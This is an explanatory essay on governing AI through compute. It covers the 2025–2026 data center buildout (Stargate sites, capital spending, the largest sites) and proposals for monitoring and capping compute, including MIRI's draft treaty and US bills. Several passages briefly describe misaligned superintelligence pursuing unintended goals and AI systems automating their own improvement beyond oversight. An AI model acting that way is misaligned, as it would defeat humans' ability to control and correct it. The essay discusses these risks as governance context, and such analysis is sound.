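# The AI data center buildout of 2025 and 2026 and what it means for compute caps and monitoring

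## Compute, data centers and the idea of governing AI through them

Compute governance is an approach to regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware that AI models run on. "Compute" means both computing capacity and the chips that supply it. Proponents want governments to know where specialized AI chips are and what large numbers of them are doing, and some also want legal limits on how much compute a single project may use. When researchers set out the idea at length in early 2024, the largest AI installations drew dozens of megawatts of electricity. In 2025 and 2026, a few companies built sites more than ten times that size. The chips now sit in large, conspicuous places with few owners, which should make them easier to count. A great deal of money also depends on keeping them running.

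### Chips, clusters and campuses

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) decided whether to include unfamiliar chips in the dataset for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by looking for circuits dedicated to that multiplication, support for the short number formats common in AI training, very fast memory, and a record of use in training a notable model. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known AI chips. Google and Amazon design their own, called TPU and Trainium respectively.

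Operators stack the chips in cabinets called racks. A standard Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware through satellite images and public records. Air cannot carry away that much heat from so small a space, so the chips are cooled by liquid running through metal plates on them. The heat then goes to rows of chillers or cooling towers outside the building, which satellites can photograph.

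A cluster is any set of chips that works as a single computer. Epoch AI defines a data center as one or more buildings that are near each other, share a hardware owner or an operator, and contain AI chips. A group of such buildings is also called a campus. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings as near each other if they are less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not they share a network. This loose definition does no harm in a database, but it would matter a good deal in a law that limited compute per site, because an owner could avoid the limit by building two halves of the same project 12 kilometers apart.

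### Training, inference and experiments

Training is the process that produces a model. A computer works through a vast body of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. This work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a chip's speed.) Recent frontier training runs take around 10^26 FLOP. Ostrovsky calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if everyone on Earth did one of these operations per second, the job would take about 400 million years.

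Inference means running a finished model, for customers or for the developer's own research. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's reply takes roughly 10^14 FLOP, so a frontier training run uses as much compute as something like a trillion replies. Around a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so inference uses a lot of compute in total.

A third use of compute, which gets less attention, is the work a company does before committing to a final training run: trying out ideas at smaller scale, generating artificial training data, and training models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The final runs' share of actual operations is probably higher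 than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a roughly even split of OpenAI's compute between research and development and inference. If the 2024 proportion still held, final training runs took about a twentieth of the company's compute. A rule aimed only at those runs would not cover the rest, and the same chips can do all three kinds of work.

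### Why large runs favor one place

Operators usually spread a training run over many chips by dividing the data. In each step, every group of chips processes its share of a batch and works out how the weights should change. The groups must then exchange and combine their results and update their copies of the model before the next step can begin. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a very large hypothetical run in which this happens 1.8 million times, about once every five seconds. A slow link therefore repeatedly leaves expensive chips idle. Inside a building, operators also divide single layers of the model, and even single multiplications, among chips, which requires even faster links.

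Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the plain version of this method. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at a typical home upload speed, one exchange of updates for a model with 671 billion weights would take about eight days, and the whole run 5,000 years. With dedicated optical fiber, spreading the hypothetical run across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer network would add at most 5% to its time. Companies have favored single campuses because one site means fewer points of failure, simpler engineering and one set of permits, but a developer could give up those advantages and train across many sites.

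### Units

Chips differ in speed, so a bare count of them says little. Analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the conversion:

H100e = peak 8-bit speed in FLOP/s ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, is the largest site by compute in Epoch AI's data. It has about 1.1 million H100e, or a peak of 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Real training runs reach perhaps 30% of peak, and at that rate the whole site would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 42 hours. This estimate will soon be out of date, because Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The H100e unit measures peak arithmetic and ignores memory and networking. An H100 also runs only about half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with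 8-bit ones, so mixing the two formats introduces a factor-of-two error.

Electricity comes in two measures as well. IT power feeds the computers. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead:

Facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

Epoch AI assumes that the ratio of a data center's total power to its IT power is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power, so the whole facility would draw about 1.24 gigawatts at the default ratio. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) compares a gigawatt to the electricity use of around a million US homes.

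### Four properties of compute

The argument for using this hardware as a point of control comes, in its standard form, from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a range of universities, and they credit T. Hwang with having raised the subject in 2018. Their reasoning starts from what happens after training. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, and a single copy runs on a modest number of chips, so a government that waits until a dangerous model exists may never find all the places where people are using it. It would have to act earlier, on the inputs to training. Those are data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and the paper rates each of them, along with the finished model, on four properties:

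| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because frontier AI needs tens of thousands of chips, and these need a large building, heavy cooling, a grid connection and permits. Sastry and colleagues caution that someone might hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. They also note that finding a data center does not reveal which models it hosts, so the owner has to monitor and report that.

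Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, by disconnecting a cable if necessary. They are also rivalrous, meaning that one user's computation takes up capacity that nobody else can use at the same time. Published algorithms are neither excludable nor rivalrous. The US government, for example, tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. The excludability of chips matters more because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a cloud company can cut them off.

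The 2024 paper slightly overstates how quantifiable computing power is when it describes it as easy to measure, report and verify. That is fair for hardware, because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. It is harder to establish how many FLOP went into training a particular model, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that methods for measuring training compute were not yet fully standardized. A limit on training runs would therefore rest on weaker evidence than a limit on chips.

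The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A government that wants a register of chips therefore has few factories to watch. Sastry and colleagues also put Nvidia's share of the market for data center GPUs above 90%, but chip design is less concentrated than that figure suggests, because it leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips, which are not GPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts five major vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

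Governing AI through compute is useful only as long as dangerous capabilities require a lot of compute, as the 2024 paper says. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability needs, so each year more models with that capability fall below a fixed threshold. Some narrow models may also be dangerous at small scale. The paper also warns that compute controls could expose private and commercial information and concentrate power in whoever runs them, and it therefore recommends excluding small-scale computing from the controls altogether.

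### Checking what a run was for

A year earlier, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how inspectors who know where the chips are could tell what they are used for, since a facility training a beneficial model looks the same as one training a model for criminals. The proposal has three parts. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Developers keep a transcript of every training run, including the data and settings, and inspectors check a random sample of chips to confirm that the transcript would have produced the snapshots. Governments track chips from the factory onward so that nobody can build a secret stockpile. The scheme exempts gaming computers and is designed to let developers keep their models and data confidential. Shavit presented it as a set of open technical problems, and noted that hundreds of thousands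 of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features.

### Monitoring, caps and pauses

Shavit's checks would work equally well for enforcing a requirement to report large training runs or a ban on them. Public debate often treats such measures as one thing, although the burdens they place on companies are very different.

Monitoring means collecting information on where chips are and what they do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, but it did not limit the size of either. The cluster threshold equals about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit speed, and Colossus 2 has about 22 times as much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

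A compute cap is a binding upper limit that lawmakers could set on a training run, a site, an owner or a country. A cap per run would still let a company make as many runs and serve as many customers as it likes. A cap on a country's chips would restrict inference too. Sastry and colleagues list a physical cap as one option, which would limit the links between chips so that no one could join enough of them for a very large run.

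A pause halts the training of more capable models for a fixed or open-ended period, while existing models may stay in service. Data centers could keep running at full power for inference during a pause, so an inspector who only counts chips or reads the electricity meter would learn little about compliance. A cap on training compute is not a pause, because developers with better algorithms can train a more capable model with the same number of FLOP.

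### Could it be done, and would anyone do it?

These measures depend on feasibility, meaning whether one or more governments could carry them out, and on willingness, meaning whether any government would adopt them. The early literature dealt mostly with feasibility. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) recommended the approach because it is feasible, and Sastry and colleagues wrote in a longer paper that society could monitor and restrict compute "should it choose to do so". The buildout may have made the measures more feasible and governments less willing to adopt them. Epoch AI estimates that a campus with a gigawatt of facility power costs about $30 billion, which makes it hard to hide and expensive to leave idle.

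Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that without a way to check that others are complying with an agreement, states may refuse to limit their own AI development for fear that rivals will carry on. They say verification requires confirming that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Progress on either could make governments more willing to sign. But many of the technical tools have yet to be built or seriously tested, so progress also depends on someone wanting them enough to fund the work. Reliable verification would still not give a government a reason to accept limits in the first place. Baker and colleagues think a shock might, such as a terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI or a narrowly avoided crisis. They point to how quickly rival states cooperated after the Cuban Missile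 Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

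## What was built: Stargate, capital spending and gigawatt sites

Published totals for the AI buildout often combine operating data centers with ones that are under construction or only announced. Land clearing can start years before the last chips arrive, and the owner of a half-finished campus may already be training models in its first buildings. Inspectors can only count installed chips, so the feasibility of monitoring depends on operating capacity. Contracts for unbuilt capacity matter more for willingness to accept a cap, because the companies that signed them could lose money under one even if construction hasn't started.

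### Stargate from announcement to late 2026

The best-known project of the buildout is Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank to spend $500 billion on data centers for OpenAI. They announced it at the White House in January 2025. Eighteen months later, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) reported that the project carried serious risks and that its organizers still had to prove they could turn the plan into working infrastructure.

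Most of the capacity comes through Oracle. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to invest more than $300 billion in 4.5 gigawatts of new sites, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. By April 2026 there was visible activity at seven US sites. The table below is based on Epoch AI's survey from that month, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), and on later records for the first three sites. Power figures are for the whole facility at full size.

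| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned power | Latest recorded state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | Running (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Under construction, first building expected August 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Stack Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Under construction, completion expected end of 2028 |
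| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Frame and roof of first building going up (March 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundations (February 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundations (March 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared (February 2026) |

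The seven sites total a little over 9 gigawatts, but only Abilene is running, so roughly an eighth of the planned capacity exists. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capital cost at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500 billion that the partners announced.

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, crews began clearing land at the site in May 2024, the first of eight buildings was running by late September 2025, and four were running by May 2026. On September 10, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six buildings, with 618 megawatts, to the customer. He gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI assumes they started around November 1, because in March Building 8 looked much as Building 3 had seven months before opening. Elsewhere on the page, Epoch AI dates Building 3's opening a month later, which would move the estimate to late November. Both estimates are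 extrapolated from satellite images, and the two buildings account for a quarter of the site's 824 megawatts of IT power.

Four companies are involved in what is usually called OpenAI's data center at Abilene. According to the data center directory Baxtel, Crusoe built the buildings on Lancium's campus and leases them to Oracle, which owns and runs the servers that OpenAI uses. In New Mexico, the developers are Stack Infrastructure, which belongs to the asset manager Blue Owl, and BorderPlex Digital Assets. Oracle will lease that campus for 18 years, with OpenAI as the final customer, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Under rules like those in President Biden's 2023 order, Oracle would have to report the clusters at both sites, and OpenAI would have to report the training runs.

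Plans have changed even after construction began. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took up the adjacent 900-megawatt site with Crusoe, and construction there continues. In Lordstown, SoftBank bought a former General Motors plant for $375 million. Early plans included a key Stargate data center there, but the plant now mainly makes servers and other data center equipment.

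Schedules have slipped as well. Bisnow reported that the Shackelford County campus was expected to be complete in 2026. By April 2026, Vantage was promising only to hand over the first building late that year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* estimates that this building will be ready in August 2027, based on a Texas filing that puts the end of construction in February 2027 and a further six months to install and test equipment. The tenth building would follow in November 2028.

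Problems securing power could delay the Stargate site in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a plan to run it on up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. In September 2026 Oracle cited possible delays in securing that power when it sent the developer a "force majeure" notice, which a company uses when events beyond its control keep it from meeting a contract. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), a Reuters story, relies on one unnamed person for the terms. According to this person, Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances and is responsible for the debt costs, while Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project. The notice lets Oracle pay a lower, development-stage rent for longer. If this person is right, a delay would postpone the compute without releasing anyone from paying for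 it. Oracle has said that the project remains on schedule.

Oracle has since raised more money by selling stock and bonds in November. On November 20 it announced that these sales and financing from its suppliers fully covered its contract with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

In August 2026, after the seven sites, OpenAI announced its largest single commitment, a 20-year lease on a campus at a former uranium processing plant in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate the campus. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) calls it a 10-gigawatt campus, as is usual. OpenAI's own figure is for at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, and the computers will get less power than the plants can supply. The first 800 megawatts of computing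 capacity should open in 2028, and construction should last through 2032. Ten gigawatts is about half the facility power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's data, which cover several countries and had about 20.4 gigawatts in November 2026.

Nvidia has taken on part of the risk in Ohio. It guarantees the first 4.25 gigawatts of the lease and is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. It has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI backs out and no other tenant replaces it, and to pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site for less than its value. A compute cap that left the campus empty could therefore cost Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, a great deal on top of lost sales.

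### Capital spending

Spending is easier to track at the large cloud companies, which report capital spending (capex) every quarter. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

| Company | Spent in Q3 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
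| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent 84% as much in that one quarter as in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. The growth rate implies that they spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual pace of $455 billion. Actual spending in 2025 was probably somewhat lower, since spending was still rising during the year. The guidance for 2026 is nearly three times the 2024 figure, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely.

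The October total is slightly lower than the $720 to $745 billion the companies indicated in July. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

Other counts give quite different totals, partly because they include different companies. Many include Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene. Fitzgerald's total covers four companies and omits Oracle and SpaceXAI, the owners of two of the three largest sites in the world. Epoch AI, using a broader count, describes AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year.

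Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter, and cloud spending also pays for ordinary storage and web hosting. A narrower measure, which counts only US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking, came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

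Leases complicate capital spending totals the most. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases but a count of cash spending would leave out. Neither measure includes leases that have not yet begun. At the end of September, Google had $152 billion of these and similar obligations, plus $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its capex for the year. Meta owns only 20% of two projects in Texas and Louisiana that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald could not tell whether even the 20% appears in Meta's reported capex.

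Estimates for a single campus vary for similar reasons. Vantage described its Shackelford County site as a $25 billion project, while Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $53 billion. Vantage presumably counted only what it would build itself, excluding the chips Oracle will install.

### The largest operating sites

Epoch AI's data from late November 2026 put these five sites at the top, all of them in the United States:

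| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

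The order changes from month to month. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. These estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true power about 80% of the time. The gap between the top two sites is smaller than that, so their ranking by power could be wrong. Colossus 2 has a clearer lead in compute, and its figures are better supported than most. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that SpaceX disclosed chip counts for the site in a filing to investors, including a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors.

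Abilene has about 25% more compute than New Carlisle but uses about 20% less power. Its newer Nvidia chips provide about 1,240 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 790 for the Amazon Trainium chips at New Carlisle. Under the same cap on megawatts, a company with Abilene's chips could therefore have over 50% more compute than one with New Carlisle's.

The sites also use less power than their capacity, typically 60–80% of it on average, because chips sit idle at times and need maintenance. A site's total capacity does not show the size of any one training run, because an operator can divide the chips among several customers and jobs.

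### How long the sites took to build

Epoch AI measures construction time from when satellite images or permits show land clearing. It counts a building as operational when there are signs that it is drawing power, or by default 150 days after the roof is finished, provided cooling and power equipment are in place. Companies use "operational" less consistently, with some meaning that a site has power and others that the chips are running.

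By this measure, Colossus 2 went from land clearing in February 2025 to a first cluster of 239 megawatts in under 8 months, and to 946 megawatts in under 16 months. SpaceXAI started with an existing building and set up gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Abilene took 16 months for its first building and about 29 for all eight. In November 2025, Epoch AI put the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years, based partly on projected dates.

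At that time Epoch AI also predicted when five sites would pass a gigawatt: New Carlisle in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February, Microsoft's site in Fayetteville (now listed as Fairwater Atlanta) in March, Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Epoch AI's later power estimates, with its standard allowances for cooling and other overhead, put New Carlisle above a gigawatt in March, Colossus 2 in June and Abilene in about November. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are probably still below a gigawatt. The forecasts were two to four months too early for the three sites that reached a gigawatt, and by more for the other two. Prometheus has also missed Epoch AI's June 2026 projection that it would have a million H100e by October.

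Delays of a few months matter little for monitoring. Even the fastest builder on this list took more than a year to reach a gigawatt, so most sites that could open at that size in 2027 should already be visibly under construction. The two largest sites by planned power that Epoch AI tracks are Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts of IT power, and the expanded New Carlisle, at 1,925 megawatts, both due for completion in 2028.

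### Why compute grows faster than power

The power of the largest single site has doubled about every ten months, against seven for its compute. Over a year, those rates mean 3.3 times the compute on 2.3 times the power. The difference comes from the chips, which do more arithmetic per watt with each generation:

Growth in compute = growth in power × growth in compute per watt

3.3 ≈ 2.3 × 1.4

The last factor is consistent with a separate estimate in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. This agreement helps because the trend in record sites rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, the growth in compute ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. At 2.3 times a year, compute would double every ten months, no faster than power.

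Some of the apparent gain in efficiency came at the start of the period, when a site with Nvidia's chips replaced one with Google's as the largest. In August 2024 the largest site was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 340 H100e per megawatt. A month later it was Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first large site, with about 720. Colossus 2 now has about 1,180, an improvement of around 25% a year on Colossus 1.

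Epoch AI wrote in June that it expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and then Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana would bring growth in the size of the largest site back to trend. It has since lowered its figure for the planned size of Cedar Rapids from about 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. A cap on power per site would in any case loosen by about 40% a year if regulators left the number of megawatts unchanged.

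### How much of the world's compute is in the largest sites

The five largest sites hold about 4.85 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20.2 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, so these sites would hold less than a quarter of the total even if no chips had been sold since. World AI compute has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that pace continued, and chips take about three months to go from sale to use, about 45 million H100e were running by late November 2026. The five largest sites would then hold about 11% of the world's AI compute, and Colossus 2 about 3%. These shares are rough, but the estimated total would have to be far too high for a few sites to hold most of the world's AI compute.

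The buildout has not obviously made compute more concentrated by site. Compute at the world's largest site has doubled at the same rate as the global total, so the largest site's share has stayed about level. In September 2026, the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked held an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The rest was at sites it had not yet cataloged, and few of those are likely to be very large, because Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first.

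Compute is much more concentrated by owner than by site. Epoch AI calculated that five companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, but they spread it over many sites. Developers who rent compute also spread it out. Around that time, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents across all its data centers, and only about 255,000 of them, or 15%, were in Abilene.

How much a rule covers therefore depends heavily on the size at which it begins to apply. A rule for sites with at least a gigawatt of facility power would cover three of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, with perhaps 7% of the world's AI compute. The threshold in Biden's order was much lower, and just one of Abilene's eight buildings is more than twice that size.

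## What plans for compute caps and monitoring require

Some plans for governing compute would start counting chips in clusters far smaller than a gigawatt campus, or even than those in Biden's order. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues against building superintelligence, wants inspectors to monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The bills before the US Congress mostly regulate the companies that train models and contain little about where the chips are. A third plan relies on the threat of sabotage and could, in theory, work without a treaty. Large, visible sites help all three plans, though some more than others.

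### A halt agreed between states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty. The paper defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and that a misaligned ASI could cause human extinction. The halt they propose could last for decades, though people could keep using existing models.

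The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring by the coalition of states that enforces the treaty, and smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is about a hundredth of the compute used for a recent frontier run, and some models that anyone can download took more than that limit to train. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the treaty would prohibit training either model again. They prefer a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires.

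FLOP leave no trace that an inspector can see from outside, so the treaty limits hardware as well. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take more than three years to reach the upper training limit:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.3) ≈ 1.05 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 3.3 years

Colossus 2 could do the same work in about 20 minutes. However, the 16 chips would pass the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 12 days, so the hardware limit does little to enforce the approval rule for mid-sized runs.

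In a summary with the same title, the MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that member states would consolidate their chips into a smaller number of declared data centers. The buildout has already done some of this consolidation. But more than half of the world's AI compute is outside the sites that Epoch AI tracks, and governments would have to find most of it. Scher and colleagues suggest combining supply chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a place it finds suspicious.

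The search would have to be very thorough, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. If the search missed 1% of the H100e sold by the end of 2025, someone who gathered them in one place could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days.

New chips are easier to track because few factories make them, but a manufacturer's records may show only the first buyer. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

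Inside the declared sites, inspectors would first have to tell whether chips were training new models or running old ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access until tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips can do some of this work. Their plan particularly supports independent checks by the United States and China. Chinese inspectors might therefore spend months in the same building as an American company's model weights, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the plan's risks.

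Limits on training compute would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^24 in a little over four years, and developers could reach it with training runs that the treaty allows. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, alone cut the compute required by an estimated factor of 7.2.

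For this reason the treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or that undermines verification. It would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers, run whistleblower programs and check that mid-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The buildout helps little with this part of the plan because, although inspectors can watch the chips that a large experiment needs, a researcher can work out a better algorithm almost anywhere.

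The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Other states would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and could face sanctions if they refused. If a country persisted in trying to build ASI, the coalition could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The draft is fairly vague about these, but the coalition would ultimately rely on coercion.

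Scher and colleagues write that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement" and that the two governments are "not sufficiently concerned about the risks from ASI to agree to halt". They expect that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures that need less support. They acknowledge that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Those costs have probably grown since November 2025 because the companies building data centers have taken on long leases and other commitments.

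The plan also has a time limit. Scher and colleagues thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, provided the halt came before AI could automate much of AI research. After that, just running an existing model could produce dangerous advances, so inspectors would also have to control inference, which is more invasive. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *RTFB*, a commentary on two California bills, that AI systems could be improving themselves in this way within a year.

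A country that left the agreement would still have its chips, so it could quickly start a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues considered having states decommission both the chips and the supply chain, which might take a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive plan so that existing AI services would stay available.

### Reporting duties, licenses and growth limits

Governments that do not want a halt can ask for information instead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois already have on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it does not require anyone to count chips or look for data centers. Regulators rely largely on developers to recognize that they have passed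 the threshold.

The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would set similar rules nationally. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to third-party audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft covers only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. A well-funded new company with no customers could therefore train a frontier model without being a "frontier developer". The state laws use revenue only to determine which frontier developers count as large.

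Licensing goes further than reporting because a developer has to wait for permission. A compute license would be required before a training run above some threshold, as in the middle band of MIRI's treaty. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December 2026, would instead require a license to release advanced models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A release license is easier to enforce because the public can see when a company launches a product. But by then the company has finished training the model and may be using it for its own research.

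The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would address this problem by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external use. It also comes closer than the other federal bills to a compute cap, because it would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

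A limit on capabilities would need different evidence from a limit on inputs. For capabilities, CAISI would have to rely on tests, and someone would have to choose a scale on which growth rates are meaningful. Compute is an obvious input to limit and already has a unit, but a growth limit requires reliable measurements at both the start and end of the period.

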